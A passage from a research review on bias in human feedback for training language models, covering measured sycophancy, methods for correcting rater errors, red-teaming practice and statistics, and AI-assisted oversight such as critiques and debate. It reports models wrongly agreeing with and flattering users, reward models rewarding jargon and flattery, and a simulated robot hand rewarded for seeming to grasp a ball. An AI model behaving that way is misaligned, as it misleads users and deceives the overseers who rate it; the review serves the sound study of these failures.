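Shapira and colleagues suggest their results support taking feedback from explicit rules or AI systems instead of human raters. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can introduce a similar bias. They asked a model to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the model wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

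They then trained a small Llama model on the judges' scores. When the instructions emphasised a value, the model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured its opposite. The difference appeared for all 20 values, but the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

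### Sycophancy before the ratings

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, training on ratings should make models much more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They tested separately whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

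Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training. In the advice test, the models scored 41–53% after pretraining, 75–84% after instruction tuning, and 74–88% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average, and left it the same or lowered it in the other five.

The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose tendency to adopt users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage. In that stage, the developers rewarded answers whose correctness a program could verify, rather than training on preferences. An outside check on some answers evidently doesn't prevent sycophancy on questions it doesn't cover.

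These results weaken the claim that ratings create sycophancy, but they are compatible with the covariance result, which predicts only small changes when a model is already close to one extreme. SmolLM3, for example, adopted the user's opinion 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. The training data did lean towards agreement, even where the models' behaviour barely changed. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers were, on average, more strongly associated with the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

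Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, during instruction tuning, because many of the examples were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. Their three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that the weight a developer gives to user ratings can matter a lot in a larger product.

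### How sycophantic are recent models?

Measurements from 2026 show sycophancy in every model tested, but the amount depends heavily on the model and on how sycophancy is defined. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model gave users more considerations for their view than against it, and on average agreed with and flattered them. Sycophancy trended slightly upward across models released since 2024, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136).

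Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite such agreement. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers have therefore nearly eliminated this behaviour in some models, at least on errors that a grader can identify. (The study does not cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.)

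Inappropriate agreement rose in every model when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the figures don't estimate how often real users receive such answers.

The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for users who showed little openness to other views and 14% for users who showed a lot. In the human comparisons, the preference for answers that validated the user was also stronger when the user showed little openness.

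## Can training correct for the known biases of raters?

The agreement penalty in the previous section adjusts the reward after raters have made their judgments. Other methods model how raters err, so that training can recover what they would have chosen without those errors. These methods must separate what raters want from the mistakes they make, and ratings alone don't contain enough information for that.

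### Why ratings alone cannot reveal a bias

Suppose that 80% of raters choose answer A, which endorses learning styles, over answer B, which corrects the idea. We can add a number $w$ to the Bradley-Terry model for how reliably raters choose what they want:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w\,[\,r(A) - r(B)\,]\big)$$

The usual model has $w = 1$. At $w = 0$, raters choose at random, and when $w$ is negative they tend to choose the answer they would want less if they judged correctly.

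Two explanations now fit the ratings equally well. Raters may want A, with a lead of 1.39, and choose reliably ($w = 1$). Or they may want B, with the same lead, but choose against it because of a bias ($w = -1$). Both predict that 80% will choose A, so collecting more ratings won't show which is right. But a model trained on the first explanation would endorse learning styles, and one trained on the second would correct the myth.

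Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observation wouldn't help.

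Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between ones that fit equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner together. Putting a minus sign in front of both produces the opposite explanation and adds almost no length to the program. Some absurd explanations are also among the shortest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or wants to do exactly what they do and never errs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation would be longer because it would have to include details such as why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

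They support that last claim with informal arguments, not a proof. Real wants and real errors produced the behaviour, so its shortest description might include both. Even then, the opposite explanation would be about as short.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. With enough data, a few such assumptions might let us infer the rest. For factual questions, we can reasonably assume that raters want the correct answer. But a large majority may share a misconception, as in the earlier example of the 101 raters, so we also need an assumption about when raters err.

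### Judging raters by how often they agree

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's accuracy without an answer key. It starts with a provisional key, such as the majority's answers, and measures how often each rater agrees with it. It then recalculates the key, giving more weight to the raters who agreed more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

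If a question has two equally likely answers and raters err independently, a rater with accuracy $a$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A psychologist who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a teacher who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the psychologist outvotes three such teachers but not four.

This method can correct some errors that a simple majority vote would keep, if a better-informed rater has earned enough weight on other questions. If too many teachers share the error, the psychologist is outvoted and the method also lowers its estimate of her accuracy.

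The method also has the same ambiguity as the ratings of A and B. If we reverse every answer in the key and change each rater's accuracy from $a$ to $1-a$, the ratings are exactly as probable as before. Users of the method resolve this by assuming that raters are usually right. That may be true on average across all questions but false for the ones where raters share a misconception.

### Giving less weight to ratings that look biased

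Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, estimate the reliability of each rating instead of each rater. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of $D$ at which the weight falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, for example, a choice with a 20% probability of bias has a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability has a weight of 0.05. The reward model treats a choice with a low weight as almost random and learns little from it.

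The judge assesses the rater's choice and not just the question, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps nearly full weight. Suppose three of four raters choose the biased answer and the fourth chooses the correct one. With equal weights, the biased answer leads by 1.10. With weights of 0.05 for the three and 0.95 for the fourth, the correct answer leads by more than 2.5. But if all four had chosen the biased answer, it would still lead, because any positive weight favours the answer the rater chose.

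Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 cognitive biases. They generated the ratings instead of collecting them from people, and usually marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model that had answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly beforehand.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers after training with equal weights | Correct answers after training with adjusted weights |
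|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The fall to 1.8% is consistent with the calculations in the previous section, where a majority for the false answer nearly eliminated the true one. Adjusting the weights prevented this, but only for biases that the judge could recognise. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weights. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was 1 point or less.

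Horter and colleagues also had to correct the judge. They used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where its verdicts were consistently backwards, and reversed those verdicts. They chose $k$ and $\theta$ using examples with known correct answers. A developer would therefore need to identify each bias and already have some correct answers.

Much of the improvement may also come from the judge's own opinion of which answer is better. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, so their results don't show how well the model would have done if they had trained it on the judge's verdicts alone.

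Scores on TruthfulQA, used as a check on general performance, did not change significantly. Since that test covers popular false beliefs, this also suggests that training a model to avoid cognitive biases doesn't make it better at rejecting those beliefs.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions may also change a rater's judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no data.

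They illustrate the possible effect with invented figures. Suppose 20% of ratings come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The comforting answer's overall share then rises by 3 points. If that takes it from 50% to 53%, its reward is 0.12 higher than the alternative's. In the ideal case from the previous section, training at β = 5 would then make such answers more frequent, from 20% to 31%.

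Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove that shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimates less precise, but the 3-point shift would remain even if every rater worked independently. Checking the reward model against other ratings from the same workforce wouldn't reveal the shift either.

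The proposed audit would look for choices that change over a work session or with the workload, after accounting for the topic. It wouldn't require correct answers, because it would compare the same people's choices under different conditions. But it would require records that AI companies rarely publish, and it wouldn't detect a teacher's belief in learning styles, which doesn't depend on how tired the teacher is.

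### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also give misleading feedback because they are mistaken about what the system is doing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Ordinary training would reward the hand for hovering there.

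Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If the developer knows that the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval shows that the rater values grasping. Lang and Forré prove that a developer who knows the raters' beliefs can work out the raters' values, provided those beliefs vary enough across the examples. Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, but they also show that a broader model can be enough if it includes the person's actual way of judging as one possibility. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

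In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider what raters believe the system will be able to do after training. A rater who assumes that a car will drive perfectly might prefer a short route along a cliff, even though a car that drives less well should take the longer route.

To find out whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. These two groups and a third that saw neither video then compared faster driving with more cautious driving. They recruited 259 people and analysed the answers of 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly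 from the third.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the system currently does. This is easier than modelling their beliefs, and it should help whenever the developer knows more about the system than the raters do. But the mistaken belief in learning styles is about the world rather than the system, and the developer may hold it too.

### Errors that the reward model adds

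Some errors that look like rater bias arise when the reward model learns from the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reward models give too much credit for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and had three people compare each of 100 pairs.

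Across the five features, the preferences of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%, worse than choosing at random. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

The ratings used for training may have contributed. When only one answer in a pair contained lists or similar formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. But as Hahm and colleagues point out, comparisons don't record why raters chose an answer, so they may have judged these answers reasonably well while the reward model learned the wrong reason for their choices.

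To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and added it to the answer that raters had rejected. Retraining on these pairs lowered the average rate of conflict to 32.5%. The rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

The researchers call the two increases overcorrection, because the original reward models had favoured flattery less often than people did. But if people like flattery more than they should, a reward model that disagrees with them may be an improvement, even though a test that treats the human majority as correct would count the disagreement as an error.

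The researchers also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Using a language model to detect raters' biases, as Horter and colleagues did, may therefore introduce new ones.

### Which errors remain

All these corrections rely on something besides the biased ratings. The agreement penalty and the rewritten pairs require someone to identify the bias in advance, Dawid and Skene's method requires some of the ratings to be free of it, and Horter and colleagues' weights require both.

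When the bias is a habit of reasoning, identifying it can be enough to let developers test for it. They can use paired questions, as Itzhak and colleagues did, without knowing the correct answers. There is also some evidence that a correction can carry over to new cases. Horter and colleagues trained a model on a separate set of questions about eight biases, and its accuracy on 100 anchoring questions from the main dataset was 44.3%, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

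False beliefs are harder to correct this way because they don't follow a general pattern. Knowing that learning styles are a myth doesn't help anyone identify other myths, and the correction can do harm if the annotators who prepare it believe in learning styles. Suppose the judge correctly marks the answer endorsing learning styles as mistaken, but the annotators label the answer rejecting them as mistaken in all 20 of their examples. The calibration step would then reverse the judge's verdicts, and training would give the least weight to the raters who were right.

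## What can red teaming find, and what does it miss?

Developers can correct for a bias only after someone has identified it, and red teaming is one of the main ways they look for faults before release. It can find failures that testers think to look for and judges recognise. It can miss errors that testers and judges share, and most ways of estimating what the testers missed also leave out those errors.

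### How an exercise runs

Red teaming has no standard procedure. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers, and found that they differed in their goals, their testers, the time allowed and how much the organisers published. But most exercises have to go through roughly the same steps, and *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind project that included most of them.

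The organisers first chose the harms from a company safety policy, which had rules on subjects such as hate speech, stereotypes and medical topics. They then recruited over 200 testers, aiming for an even spread of genders and ethnic groups. They told each tester which rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group to target. The testers chose their own topics and held conversations with the model that averaged 16 turns.

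Two other people then used a four-point scale to judge whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their fields. The project produced 8,360 conversations.

In the last step, developers use the failures to change the model, for example by training it to give such answers less often. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problematic behaviour. None led the developers to decide against release, and the published reports often gave too little detail to show whether the problems had been fixed.

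Red teaming can miss a shared error at two points. A tester has to think of asking about it, and a judge has to recognise the answer as a failure. People who believe in learning styles would do neither. They might even report a correct answer as a failure, and the last step would then train the model towards the myth.

### Where testers look

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with samples from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. They also included real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's bad behavior. They sorted all the conversations into 20 topics by similarity. For five of these topics, the table shows what share of each source's conversations fell into the topic.

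| Topic | Anthropic testers | DEF CON testers | STAR testers | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

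Advice was the most common topic of the users' complaints, but testers in all three exercises rarely covered it. A teacher's request for help with her visual learners would probably fall under advice.

The comparison doesn't prove that the testers did a bad job, because users flag anything they dislike, while the exercises concentrated on serious harms. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, which may explain part of the last row. Users' complaints can reveal faults that testers failed to report, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, but users flag only the faults they notice, so their complaints wouldn't reveal a shared error.

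Giving testers more freedom doesn't seem to solve the problem. The instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON were more open-ended than STAR's, but their testers still concentrated on a few topics. Feffer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that testers with limited time went back to harms that were easy to produce.

More specific instructions direct the search, but they also make the results depend on what the organisers thought to ask for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, which named different kinds of harm with varying precision. An AI tester then used each version to test five models, making 22,500 attempts in all.

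Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of a successful attempt by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. A low failure count may therefore depend almost as much on the tester's instructions as on the model. These figures come from a simulation with one main AI tester and one AI judge, so they may not hold for people.

It's also unclear how much expertise helps. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public testing to widen the range of risks covered, and notes that small groups of experts can find subtler faults more quickly. But we can't separate the effects of expertise and time in the exercises from the 2024 review, because crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the projects continued testing for six or seven months before release. None of the six exercises gave a crowd of ordinary people open-ended instructions and plenty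 of time, so we don't know what such a crowd would find.

### Who recognises a failure

STAR also tested whether it helps to match judges to the group that a conversation targets. For hate speech, judges from the targeted group found a violation in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other judges. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

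The size of the overall effect is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The combined rate for judges from the targeted group is 45%. For the other judges, it is 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but their rate was 41% for each kind of violation, so their combined rate should also be about 41%. The overall gap was therefore probably about 4 points, rather than the 15 implied by the text.

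The two groups of judges also noticed different things. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's prejudiced statement. Without an independent answer key, we can't say which group was more accurate, but a panel drawn from only one group would probably have missed some of what the other noticed.

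Matching the testers made no significant difference to how often they got the model to break a rule. But the instructions had told the testers which rule to break and which group to target, so this result doesn't show whether a varied team thinks of more kinds of failure.

Many research teams don't define for themselves what counts as a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let an automated judge decide what was harmful.

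Wan and colleagues ran several automated judges on the same 1,040 answers, 48 of which a human judge had labelled as failures. Four of the automated judges missed 3, 7, 21 and 35 of the 48. The one that missed 35 has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation. Two of the automated judges gave opposite results on which of two models was safer, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

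One person provided the human labels, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that person's limits. A judge with programming experience can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may not be able to tell whether a historical claim about an unfamiliar country is true, and may accept an invented one because it sounds plausible. Checking the claim could reveal this error, but if the judge already believed the claim, the judge and the AI would share the error.

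### Do automated testers widen the search?

Automated testers are usually language models that write prompts, read the replies and try again. They can test far more prompts than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a website that sets security challenges. When users automated at least part of their work, they solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand.

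The users chose their own methods, so those who used automation may have been more skilled. The company that runs the website also did the analysis. More importantly for shared errors, each of the 30 challenges had a fixed goal, and the website checked automatically whether the user had reached it. Users didn't have to think of a new kind of failure or recognise one, so the results are evidence only that automation helps people reach a known target.

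People and automated methods find different things. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), automated methods find effective prompts that look too unnatural for a person to try, while people have come up with approaches that automated methods don't usually produce. The paper also cites evidence that the most capable models do as well as experienced human testers. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that succeeded in 78% of attempts using only approaches proposed by a model, and in 75% using only those devised by people. Combining them raised the figure to 82% or 86% (the paper gives both).

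These success rates are all for harms that someone had already listed. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that automation searches such a list more thoroughly but doesn't find what is missing from it, which usually takes someone who knows the setting where the harm occurs. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly said that experts in each field need to supply the first examples before an automated tool can work there.

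Gaikwad's argument is plausible, but he doesn't test it by asking a model to extend a list of harms. A model might be able to do this, because the chatbots that Richter and colleagues questioned directly about myths in education made fewer mistakes than educators typically do. A chatbot asked to list popular myths about teaching might well include learning styles, even if everyone on the red team believed in them.

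Automated red teaming can catch a false belief only if the tester model can recognise it as false. The tester learned from much the same human text as the model it tests, and may even be a copy of it. If both learned a misconception that few writers have challenged, the tester would be no more likely than a person to test for it. If another language model scores the results, it may have learned the same misconception.

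Automated red teaming also produces more answers to judge. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) acknowledges that human judges would have been preferable to the automated ones it used, but explains that deciding whether some answers were harmful takes specialised expertise. An automated tester could therefore elicit an unfamiliar kind of failure that no one recognises.

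### What a clean result means

Suppose testers try 300 prompts and report no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, and the prompts are a random sample, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit on the failure rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model answers 300 prompts without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Rare failures require many more prompts, and limiting the rate to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean answers.

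The calculation assumes that judges recognise every failure. If they recognise only a share $d$ of failures, the probability of a clean report is $(1-dp)^n$, and we divide the limit by $d$.

| Share of failures that judges recognise | Upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0% | none |

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers. If red-team judges did no better, 300 clean reports would still be consistent with a failure rate of 5%. The last row applies to an error that every judge shares, which the model could repeat every time and the report would still be clean.

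The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the testers sampled. Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English, and an automated judge found no unsafe answers. If we treat the requests as a random sample, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers is 3.9%. When he machine-translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the judge marked 35 of the 375 answers as unsafe (9.3%).

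No native speaker checked the translations or the verdicts. Each request appears in five languages, so the 375 prompts aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Even so, a developer would have learned little about users in Nairobi from the English result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low.

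A deliberate search for failures can provide stronger evidence than random prompts. Kaur gives a made-up example of a procedure that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and a safe model failed half as often.

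Kaur's calculation also shows why a clean report is no evidence about a shared error. If testers and judges all believe in learning styles, they will report no failure whether or not the model repeats the myth. A clean report is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the model repeats the myth.

### Estimating what the testers missed

The pattern of reported failures can give some idea of how many remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Good-Turing estimate, a method from 1953. This method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests produced 12 kinds of failure that appeared only once, the estimate is 1.2%.

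Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper limit that developers can check after every test, so they can stop testing once it is low enough. But someone still has to identify failures correctly. The researchers also offer a version in which a cheap automated judge replaces some of the labels, but the rest must still be correct. If everyone held the same misconception, answers that repeated it would be marked correct, and the limit could approach zero while the model went on repeating it.

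Another approach, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another, working separately, finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, its 30 imply a total of 60:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the teams found 50 different faults, so about 10 should remain. Suppose there are another 40 faults that neither team can recognise. Those faults don't change any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 100, so 50 faults remain instead of 10.

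The estimate can be far too low even when each team has some chance of finding every fault. Suppose there are 50 obvious faults, which each team has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 45 faults, with 32 or 33 in common, which gives an estimate of about 62 faults instead of 100. The search looks nearly complete because the teams' findings overlap so much, but nearly all of that overlap is obvious faults.

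Choosing teams with different backgrounds may expose some faults that similar teams would both miss. But if one team concentrates on medical advice and the other on computer code, they will find few of the same faults, and the formula will overestimate the total.

Planting known errors gives a more direct measure of what judges miss. If an organiser mixes 50 wrong answers into the judges' work and they catch 25, their detection rate for errors of that kind is about 50%, and the upper limit on the rate of such errors after 300 clean reports is 2% instead of 1%. To test the whole exercise, a developer could train a known fault into a copy of the model and see whether the testers find it.

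Planting an error can reveal that all the judges share it, as long as the person planting it knows it is wrong. If a psychologist plants 20 answers that endorse learning styles and a panel of teachers passes 19 of them, she has found an error the teachers share. Capture-recapture would not reveal this error if two teams of teachers both passed such answers.

Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always marked down answers to the wrong request, so a developer who had planted only such answers would have greatly overestimated the crowdworkers' ability to catch false statements.

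The choice of errors also depends on what the organiser believes. If the psychologist believed in learning styles herself, she would plant other errors, and even if the teachers caught all of them, she wouldn't learn whether they could catch the error about learning styles.

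## Can AI assistance help raters find what they would miss?

The teachers in the last example missed an error that a psychologist would have caught. Most developers can't pair every rater with a psychologist, but they can give every rater an AI model. The model can write critiques for the rater to consider, argue against another model in front of a judge, or replace the rater. There is good evidence that critiques help raters find checkable errors, and weaker evidence for the other two arrangements. Errors that raters and models share are harder to catch, because a model that learned from the same text as everyone else may repeat the same myths.

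### Critiques

In the simplest arrangement, a critic model gives the rater a list of possible faults in an answer. The rater checks each one, discards those that seem mistaken, and then rates the answer. This should help whenever confirming a fault is easier than finding it. A bug in a program may take an hour to find but only a minute to confirm once someone points to the line.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the idea on summaries of long passages. They trained a model on critiques that people had written, then asked labellers to list the faults in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that another labeller had deliberately added. Labellers found that flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had written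 the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

Even with help, labellers missed more than half of these flaws. The critic had learned from the same pool of labellers it was assisting. It could point out flaws they would have noticed with more care, but it was probably less useful for catching errors that came from beliefs they all held.

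*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI later trained to critique computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, recorded each bug, and then ranked several critiques of each altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors had planted the bugs themselves, they could tell which critiques had found them. Critics trained without planted bugs were much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors agreed less about the quality of a critique when they had no known bug to compare it with. A critic trained only on ratings has the same weakness as other models trained on ratings.

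CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT also reported far more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did.

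The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, but the critic did find apparent faults in real training data that the first rater had missed.

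Neither team trained a new model on the improved ratings to see whether it made fewer errors. McAleese and colleagues assume it would, but they warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Debate

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question. They respond to each other's arguments, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an opponent could point out its flaws.

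Debate is especially appealing for shared errors because one model has to argue against the common belief even if nobody involved doubts it, which gives the judge a reason to check. But the judge starts with an opinion. A teacher who is 95% sure that learning styles are real has odds of 19 to 1 in their favour. Suppose the debate produces evidence that is five times as likely if learning styles are a myth. A teacher who weighed it perfectly would still be 79% sure they are real (odds of 3.8 to 1) and would pick the wrong side. The same evidence would persuade a judge who started at 50%, as a judge of a checkable error might.

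Early tests of debate mostly used questions about short stories that the judges had not read, so the judges had no strong opinions to overcome. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges were more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive, and that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

That comparison favored debate because the researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right on only 50% of questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it scores 75%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that they know of no published test in which an oversight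 method has beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

Researchers tried a very short form of debate in a preliminary experiment. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each and let them discuss these with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that answered 75% correctly by itself. People who only talked to the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. People who also read a model-written argument for each of the two answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The arguments included no rebuttals, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

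### Sandwiching

To measure whether assistance works, researchers need questions that are too hard for the raters but have known answers. One way to arrange this is *sandwiching*, named for a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to answer correctly with help from the model but not from the experts. The researchers then score their answers against the experts' answers.

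Bowman and colleagues ran an influential test of this kind at Anthropic in 2022. People who could question a chatbot did better than people without it or the chatbot alone, both on exam questions from many subjects and on questions about long stories they had no time to read.

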